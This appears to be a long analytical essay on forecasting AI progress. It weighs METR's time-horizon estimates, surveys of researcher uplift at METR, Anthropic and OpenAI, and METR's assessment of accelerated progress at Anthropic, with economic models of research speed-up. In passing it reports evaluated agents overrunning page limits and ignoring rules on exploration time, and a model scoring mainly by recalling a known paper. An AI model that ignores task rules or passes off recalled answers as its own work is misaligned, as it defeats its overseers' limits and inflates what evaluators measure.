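The estimate for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was even less certain. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated certain runs. Discarding them removed the data for several of the long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. METR does not regard any of its figures for the model as a robust measurement. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the two ends of that interval are nearly six years of progress apart, so someone extrapolating from it could put the same milestone in 2027 or 2033.

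Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make. Timing a 200-hour task means paying at least one expert, and preferably several, for five weeks. If AI-driven research speeds up progress, models will outgrow such tests faster than people can build them, so forecasters will have the worst data just when the pace is changing most. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

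Tests of invention also become outdated, because a trial like Owen and Bye's needs a discovery that the model has never seen. The newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so Epoch AI will need a new discovery for each generation of models.

One alternative is to track how much AI research work has been automated. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Forecasters could extrapolate the share of automated tasks. However, the ratings are Epoch AI's own opinions, and a list of tasks can easily miss the one that ends up limiting overall progress.

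### Data from outside AI research

AI could overcome every weakness it showed in these trials and still be far from AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) only has to be good at AI research, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also has to master fields such as law, medicine and management.

AI research takes place on computers, so a laboratory can get more data about it by running more experiments. Much of the evidence in other fields depends on events that faster AI research doesn't speed up, such as whether a patient relapses after treatment or how well a contract holds up when somebody disputes it.

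*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents this as the usual view of people with long timelines. Tadepalli argues that METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic should not change their minds, because it concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. The point about the evidence is fair, but Tadepalli endorses the bottleneck only weakly, calling a bottleneck on fuzzy tasks "generally plausible" and admitting to not having thought about it nearly enough to join the debate.

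AI may be able to find some of the missing data itself. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself, and that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on an unseen test of work in a computer terminal. However, patients and courts respond more slowly than a terminal, which responds to every command within moments.

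A better reply is that AI might come to need less data. A person can become a competent doctor after seeing some thousands of patients, so it must be possible to learn the job from far less data than current models use. Finding a method that learns this efficiently is AI research, which an SAR would be good at. The data limit then holds only if such methods are hard to find, and none of the trials tested that.

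### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a member of Kirgis's team, doubts that success at delegated tasks leads to an intelligence explosion. Researchers already give agents tasks that a program can check, such as making code run faster. For an explosion to follow, agents would have to take on whole projects, with people only judging the results, and then the rest of AI research. Even then, an explosion would require that nothing else be slow enough to hold progress back.

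Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, question each of these steps. They expect agents to speed up narrow work such as making models cheaper to run, but don't think improvement on checkable tasks will lead to broad self-improvement. They leave open how soon agents will acquire the judgement for whole projects. They think new obstacles could appear even after that, including some that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet in the way. For example, few people saw how much energy supply would matter to AI until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

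On this view, people remain necessary wherever the work is hard to specify, because whoever delegates a task has to be able to describe a good result. This is easy when the task is to make code faster, since the output must stay the same and the running time must fall. But nobody can write down in advance what would make a research finding interesting, or when a failed experiment is a reason to stop.

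The argument depends on how much of AI research is of the second kind, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. AI has already come up with new ideas in areas where a computer can check them, as in the 2026 proofs in mathematics. Its record in AI research is more mixed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that beat the best human versions of a piece of chip code by more than 15%. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI has contributed to several recent improvements. But people came up with Muon, a new method from original mathematical work, which cut the training time by 21% in one step.

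Kapoor and Narayanan's point about slow components is known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

This is the CES function again, with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of research work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times as fast | That share 100 times as fast |
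|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |

Kapoor and Narayanan write that even a hundredfold speed-up of the automated part would bring only a small overall gain. That is true if humans still do half of the work, but not if they do only a tenth. Even an agent that can't replace researchers could therefore speed up progress, though by less than the table suggests, because experiments also have to wait for available chips.

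*Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, makes the case for partial automation, in which AI increasingly writes the tests as well as the code and so speeds up everyone who works on AI. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit that account well, because an agent that can set up and run hundreds of experiments in a week greatly helps a person who knows which experiments to run.

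None of the trials measured this kind of cooperation. A researcher looking over the detector agent's work after fourteen hours would probably have told it to use better data and try again, and the remaining 110 hours might have been productive. The trials therefore provide considerable evidence about whether AI can replace researchers, but little about how much it speeds them up. The one relevant finding is that Owen and Bye had to check everything the models reported, which they note makes AI less valuable for research. In Amdahl's formula, time spent checking counts as part of the work that isn't sped up.

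### How long the limits could last

Weaknesses that a program can detect will probably disappear first. The agents overran a nine-page limit, ignored rules about how long to explore and mismanaged their budgets. A company can check for these failures automatically, so it can train agents to avoid them. Opus 4.8's literature reviews and writing improved when Kirgis and colleagues turned up its reasoning setting.

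Research judgement was still poor after at least one round of new models. GPT-6 Astra did better on Epoch AI's task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it built its method from a partial copy of SDPO, which it evidently knew, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5 fell short of SDPO even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the SDPO paper, so models also struggle to implement other people's ideas. The even newer models in Hong's trial continued to rely on first attempts. These results cover only a few months, though, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Research judgement could improve as quickly as coding did if AI reviewers turn out to be reliable graders, but it could take years if they share the weaknesses of the models they grade.

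Specialists can misjudge which weaknesses will last. Before their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. The group was closer on the quality of the papers, giving a median 30% chance that one would earn at least a weak acceptance.

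The data limit could last longest, because no number of AI researchers can make a five-year medical trial finish in one year. It would delay TED-AI without delaying SAR. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as another milestone of AI research. If the data limit is real, the model could predict SAR correctly and still predict TED-AI years too early.

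## How well researchers judge their own speed-up from AI

A forecaster who allows for feedback needs to know how much AI helps researchers who stay in charge of the work, which those trials didn't measure. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI than without it, so an uplift of 2 means doing two days' work in one. Nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI, and much of the evidence comes from researchers' own reports.

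### A trial that contradicted its participants

METR ran the best-known check on such self-reports between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long tasks took with and without it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

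The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR (2026) reports a measured increase of 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developer believed it had taken about 80.

The developers knew their own code very well, which left less for an AI to add, and they weren't doing AI research. METR (2026) knows of no other study comparing perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. So the gap of about 40 percentage points, which sceptics often cite against self-reports in general, comes from 16 people using early tools.

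### Newer tools and a less reliable trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger and that AI now helps developers more than the early-2025 tools that slowed them by 19% in the first trial.

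METR distrusts the new figures because the trial often missed the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. The recorded times are also doubtful because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

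Uplift can also be estimated from records of what people did with AI. METR (2026) took one month of coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. This avoids asking people how productive they feel, but it probably overstates the gain, because the transcripts leave out work done without AI and a specialist would often have finished a task faster than the typical experienced engineer. METR also had only 34 known completion times to check the model's estimates against.

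METR then returned to asking people, this time with more careful questions, in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included researchers, engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported a threefold speed-up when asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

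Both answers can be right. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it without AI. AI sped up that task a lot but hardly moved the project forward, so the value figure is closer to what a forecast needs, though people find it harder to estimate.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. The sample is also far from random, because only about 2% of people replied to METR's emails.

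### Anthropic's staff, from 2 times to 12

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users among its staff reported a median uplift of 2. In April 2026 the company reported an uplift of 4 for Mythos Preview, based on a Slack poll of about 130 people. By October, according to Tadepalli, the figure had reached 12. The October figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff picked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treats it as very loose evidence.

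It is unclear what people mean by such a number. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers one strict reading of the April figure. An uplift of 4 would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, without AI, could do four hours of work in each hour without tiring. Cotra similarly describes an uplift of 10 as living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Few people choosing an emoji are likely to have meant this. Someone who had just finished a week's coding in a day could easily pick a high number without considering how much of the month's work had sped up that much.

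The 2025 trial is not enough to correct the answers, because its error can be measured in two ways that give very different corrections. An uplift of 12 means that work takes 8% of the time it would take without AI. Developers in the trial underestimated this percentage by 39 points, and adding 39 points gives 47%, an uplift of about 2. The same error is also an underestimate by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 12 by 1.5 gives an uplift of 8. The trial doesn't show which measure of the error, if either, would stay the same for people who report much larger gains.

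Output data at least support the direction of the trend. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. For example, if coding counts for a third of a researcher's output and keeps taking a third of the time, coding eight times as fast multiplies total output by $8^{1/3}$, which is 2. The assumption about quality is strong, since people write more low-value code when code takes less effort to write, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

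Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a poll, although people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it. The study also found that the time needed to read agents' output limits the gain. By August, agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. An emoji poll about the speed of one's own work may miss much of this reading time.

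Anthropic's official figures are much lower than an uplift of 12 for individuals, but they measure acceleration, the pace of AI progress relative to an earlier pace. In a public document in August, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible. In late September, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These figures are compatible with the higher individual uplift because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments.

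### A survey that could lean the other way

Anthropic has also surveyed staff about whether a model could replace a colleague. Its February 2026 risk report concluded, mainly from the answers of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, accepts the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but finds the survey inadequate to support it.

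The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over that job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same option as one who thought it was zero. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

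Respondents could also see the survey's purpose, because its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 people initially gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. One of them never gave a direct answer when asked again, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

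All of these flaws would make AI look less capable, while enthusiasm and the emphasis on speed probably inflate the Slack poll results, so a forecaster can't apply the same discount to everything Anthropic's staff report. METR suggests surveying managers as well, because they have to decide what AI tools are worth and may judge other people's gains more soberly than people judge their own.

### What OpenAI counted

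*Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median user in OpenAI's research organisation was running more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents worked fewer total hours than people before June, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

OpenAI's figure counts how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Fortune (2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

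Researchers were also writing code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Some of that increase must come from computing power, which had also grown a lot. Fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help. Posts in one of the main support channels fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. These figures don't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. They suggest that AI has removed a common source of delay, but they don't show how much sooner the research gets finished.

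In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set that deadline in October 2025, along with a March 2028 deadline for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

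The phrase "under human direction" is an important qualification in that definition. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also set the target and took the measurements itself, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

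*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main figures from a second report titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Some researchers were using as much as $23,000 worth of agents a day.

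If agents need help with about half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon, they are unlikely to manage many three-day tasks alone, but they can still be very useful. Someone who delegates ten afternoon-long tasks and gets four or five back finished avoids more than a day of work, and comes out ahead if finding and repairing the failures takes less time than that. The success rate and the bill for agents don't show how long the checking takes.

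Google also published research automation results in its safety report for Gemini 4. Tadepalli considers them closer to OpenAI's results than to METR's account of Anthropic, and thinks Google's recent success is evidence against a large role for AI labour. Until recently, many observers, including Tadepalli, believed Google DeepMind had fallen behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. If that help were decisive, DeepMind should have found it very hard to catch up, but its newest models compete with the best. The argument holds only if DeepMind's internal models were worse while it was catching up, which outsiders can't check. A company can also catch up by using more chips or copying methods.

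### What researchers would give up to keep AI

It might be better to ask researchers what they would trade for AI. METR asked a version of this question in its survey, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because most of the benefit goes to the employer. Some respondents gave amounts that exceeded their entire estimated pay.

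In its November report, OpenAI instead asked researchers about their teams' resources. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI rather than GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

To turn the headcount answer into an uplift, Tadepalli's calculation has to assume how output depends on the number of staff. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, a common assumption is that research labour rises with the square root of headcount, so four times the staff do twice as much. Let $u$ be the uplift from the better AI and $h$ the share of staff that researchers would give up for it. If they are indifferent between the two, then

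$$u\sqrt{1-h} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-h}}.$$

With $h = 0.4$, the uplift is about 1.3. An uplift of 7, which Tadepalli used in an earlier analysis of Anthropic, would require $h = 1 - 1/49$, meaning that Anthropic would rather lose about 98% of its researchers than go without its best AI.

The square root is only a convention, so other exponents are worth trying. Doubling the staff doubles the work done if the exponent is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.23 if the exponent is 0.3.

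| Exponent on headcount | Uplift implied by giving up 40% of staff | Staff worth giving up for an uplift of 7 | Staff worth giving up for an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.3 | 98% | 99.3% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 94% | 97% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 86% | 92% |

No plausible exponent makes the two kinds of answer consistent. Even if each additional researcher contributed as much as the one before, an uplift of 12 would be worth 92% of the staff, but OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of them.

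If each of OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days were worth a full day from an extra colleague, the research organisation would have the equivalent of 4.1 times its human workforce. Under the square-root rule, that is an uplift of about 2. For the uplift to be much higher, an agent's hour would have to be worth considerably more than a researcher's, which is possible for coding because agents do it very quickly.

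The answer about computing power is less informative. Tadepalli calculates that giving up 30% of compute also implies an uplift of about 1.3, and that an uplift of 7 would make up for losing 91% of experiment compute. Those figures fit a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of about 0.55 on labour, in which faster researchers can always make up for lost compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, an uplift of 7 would make up for losing only 46% of compute, and no uplift, however large, would make up for losing more than half. The 30% that OpenAI's researchers offered would then imply an uplift of about 1.75. So a researcher could be much faster with AI and still refuse to give up much compute. The headcount calculation doesn't have this problem, because AI and extra colleagues both add to labour.

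### Why 1.3 is probably too low

OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the best current AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out what GPT-5.2 already contributed. The total uplift is GPT-5.2's uplift multiplied by the uplift they reported. If GPT-5.2 doubled a researcher's output, which is in line with what METR's respondents reported for March 2026, the total is about 2.6. If it helped only as much as AI helped the returning developers in METR's second trial (an 18% time saving, or an uplift of 1.2), the total is about 1.6. For the total to reach 7, GPT-5.2 alone would have to have made researchers more than five times as fast.

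Forecasters who extrapolate from years when AI contributed little need the total speed-up from AI rather than the gain over GPT-5.2. That gain shows how much AI's contribution has grown in less than a year, and a 30% rise in that time would be substantial if it continued.

A median also obscures the largest gains. OpenAI's top users spend more than ten times as much on agents as the median user, and if a few of them produce a large share of the important results, the company's uplift could be well above the typical person's. Researchers may also refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. On the other hand, the question was hypothetical, so researchers could exaggerate AI's value without losing any staff.

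Tadepalli first accepted an uplift of 7 as a possible explanation for METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, but now finds it implausible. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an uplift of 7 makes overall AI progress about 1.6 times as fast, while an uplift of 1.3 makes it only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the truth to be slightly above the lower figure. Reported uplifts may be too high partly because pollsters ask for multiples. People who report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive.

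Cotra instead starts with a pace of progress and calculates the uplift needed to reach it. For AI to double the overall pace while training compute grows as before, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, which means an uplift of 4 to 9. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the uplift needed today at perhaps 10, and notes that this closely matches the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

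The match supports the polls less than it appears to, because Cotra's figure assumes that AI labour caused most of the speed-up. If Anthropic's researchers also had more computing power for experiments than the old trend would have given them, a smaller uplift from AI would be enough to explain the speed-up. The two companies may also differ, and OpenAI's researchers answered the trade-off question while Anthropic's picked the emojis. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers, if asked, would refuse to trade away 98% of their colleagues. Asking the same people both questions would show how much of the gap between 1.3 and 12 comes from the wording.

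## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

Faster researchers bring AGI closer only if models improve faster as a result. Anyone with the test scores of a company's models can measure this without asking staff how productive they feel, and METR did so at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

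### What METR saw and concluded

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures on compute and headcount, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models or get to use them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

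Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result, and much research does not fit this description. News coverage tended to omit the restriction to such tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

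The main public evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is AECI, the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

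METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It thinks factors besides AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, according to Brinsa. One researcher said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged some experiments, and that with AI they test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

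### How to find a bend in a trend

To estimate an acceleration from index scores, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a break date $\tau$:

$$S(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t-\tau).$$

Here $S(t)$ is the score of a model available at time $t$, $b$ is the old slope and $b+c$ is the new one. The acceleration is $(b+c)/b$. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new slope on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15.

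The acceleration is the new slope divided by the old one, so an error in the old slope matters as much as an error in the new one. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year, the same recent scores give an acceleration of 1.6 instead of 1.9. METR's estimate from all developers' models is lower, at 1.4, and may reflect the same problem. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

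The scale of the index causes more trouble. Indexes of this kind usually treat the chance of success on a task as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's ability and the task's difficulty. As a result, going from 90% to 95% correct on a benchmark raises a model's estimated ability almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. Anthropic's best models are near the top of many benchmarks, so their index scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the few tasks they still fail. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about this assumption.

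Choosing the break date by looking at the data can also produce a false acceleration. In *How not to detect warming acceleration*, Hausfather (2026) accepts that global warming has sped up but criticises a study that let the slope change wherever the data fitted best. That method would find a significant acceleration in many simulated climates that have none, because noise nearly always makes a straight trend look bent somewhere. The same caution applies to METR's estimate if October 2025 was chosen because the scores seemed to turn there. AI forecasters can also choose which company to look at, which gives them even more chances to find an apparent acceleration.

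### A jump, a delayed method or a faster pace

A single large jump can look like a faster pace. Suppose Anthropic's scores kept rising by 15 points a year after October 2025, but one unusually good model added an extra 10 points halfway through the next 12 months. A line fitted to the models from those 12 months and joined to the old trend would rise by about 26 points a year, which would look like a 1.75-fold acceleration.

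Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could have been such a model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models. If Anthropic trained it with more compute than expected from the trend, progress might later return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

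Unreleased models provide the best evidence that the faster progress was not just a one-time jump. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The newer internal models rule that out because they kept improving quickly. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. There may still have been both a jump and a faster pace, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well.

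A lasting change of pace doesn't have to come from AI labour either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread since updated, points to an earlier break in the trend. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast. The change came from OpenAI, which had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents with it, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic got the same improvement later, and AI progress as a whole has sped up only once.

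This is a strong objection to treating the doubled slope as evidence of feedback. It shows that a company's pace of progress can double and stay doubled without much help from AI, and the break also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary index, so it isn't just a quirk of Anthropic's benchmarks. The timing is a slight problem, because Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. For the objection to hold, Anthropic must have scaled up this kind of training only later that year.

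METR's account is compatible with both explanations. A new training method could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI labour could have sustained it a year later as the easy gains from that method ran out. METR's 80% guess concerns what sustains the pace now. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess, so outsiders can't tell how well METR ruled out nostalgebraist's explanation.

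### From a doubled pace to labour uplift

Cotra's estimate that AI must now make researchers about ten times as fast to double the pace depends on several assumptions. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.)

Let $g_A$ and $g_C$ be the growth rates of algorithms and training compute (on a logarithmic scale, so that they add up to the growth in effective compute). If training compute stays on trend and algorithms improve $m$ times as fast as before, doubling overall progress requires

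$$m g_A + g_C = 2(g_A + g_C), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}.$$

Growth in training compute didn't double, so better algorithms have to make up the difference. Cotra puts $m$ at roughly 2.5 to 3. The lower value corresponds to training compute contributing half as much as algorithms, and the higher value to both contributing equally. Kaplan said that algorithms contributed most, which suggests a value below 3.

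With compute on trend, a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights for labour and experiment compute implies a labour uplift of $m^2$. The table shows this uplift for several accelerations.

| Acceleration caused by AI | How much faster algorithms must improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 |
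| 3 | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or of 3, though an acceleration of 3 needs at least seven times as much uplift as one of 1.3. After removing the part not due to AI, Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures as an acceleration of 1.7, which needs an uplift of only about 5.

Cotra's correction for easy ideas running out sooner brings the figure for a doubled pace to about 10. The size of the correction depends on how long AI has driven the faster pace. Suppose the old pace required research effort to grow 1.7-fold a year, which is roughly what tripling staff and chips every year achieves if researchers duplicate much of each other's work. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, each year uses up an extra year and a half's worth of ideas. The uplift needed to hold that pace then rises from about 6 at the start to 9 after three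 months, 14 after six months and more than 30 after a year.

An uplift of 10 is therefore consistent with AI having driven the acceleration for a few months, but not with AI alone having driven it since October 2025. This is another reason to accept METR's view that something else contributed early on.

The calculation also assumes that labour can always substitute for experiments to some extent. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.8, rather than the 1 that Cobb–Douglas assumes, doubling the pace takes an uplift of 8 to 14 even before ideas get harder to find. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can never more than double while experiment compute stays on trend, so no uplift could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If chips are that tight a bottleneck, either AI labour alone didn't double Anthropic's pace or its researchers got more chips.

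### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic's researchers probably did get more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but made no equally firm claim about the compute used for experiments. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli argues that it would be crazy for Anthropic to leave it there after seeing a huge gain in its researchers' productivity.

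In Ryan Greenblatt's model of AI progress, twice the usual experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Cotra's method gives between 1.2 and 1.3. Twice the experiment compute would also halve the labour uplift needed to double the pace of progress, from between 6 and 9 to between 3 and 4.5. That lower range is much easier to reconcile with what OpenAI's researchers said they would trade for better AI.

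Tadepalli goes further and expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI labour does. Cotra calculates that each would then have to be 2.5 to 3 times its trend level. If Anthropic's spending resembles OpenAI's in 2024, when final training runs used only 10% of research and development compute, it probably couldn't get enough chips by taking them from those runs. It would need to buy many more chips or take them from other work, such as serving customers.

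Even if Tadepalli is right about the chips, AI could still be the underlying cause, if the company moved them to researchers because AI had made those researchers more productive. Whether the acceleration came directly from chips or from AI labour still matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep tripling researchers' share of its chips. An acceleration that came mostly from a larger share would level off once the share stopped growing, whereas AI labour could keep improving.

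Tadepalli also cites Google's return to the group of leading AI companies, but this is weaker evidence. It counts against the idea that a company with a small lead in automated research will inevitably extend that lead. We can infer much less from it about whether AI is speeding up research, because Google also uses AI to do research, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all be progressing faster than they would without it.

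Tadepalli also thinks people changed their minds too readily after METR's report and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that the report shouldn't have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

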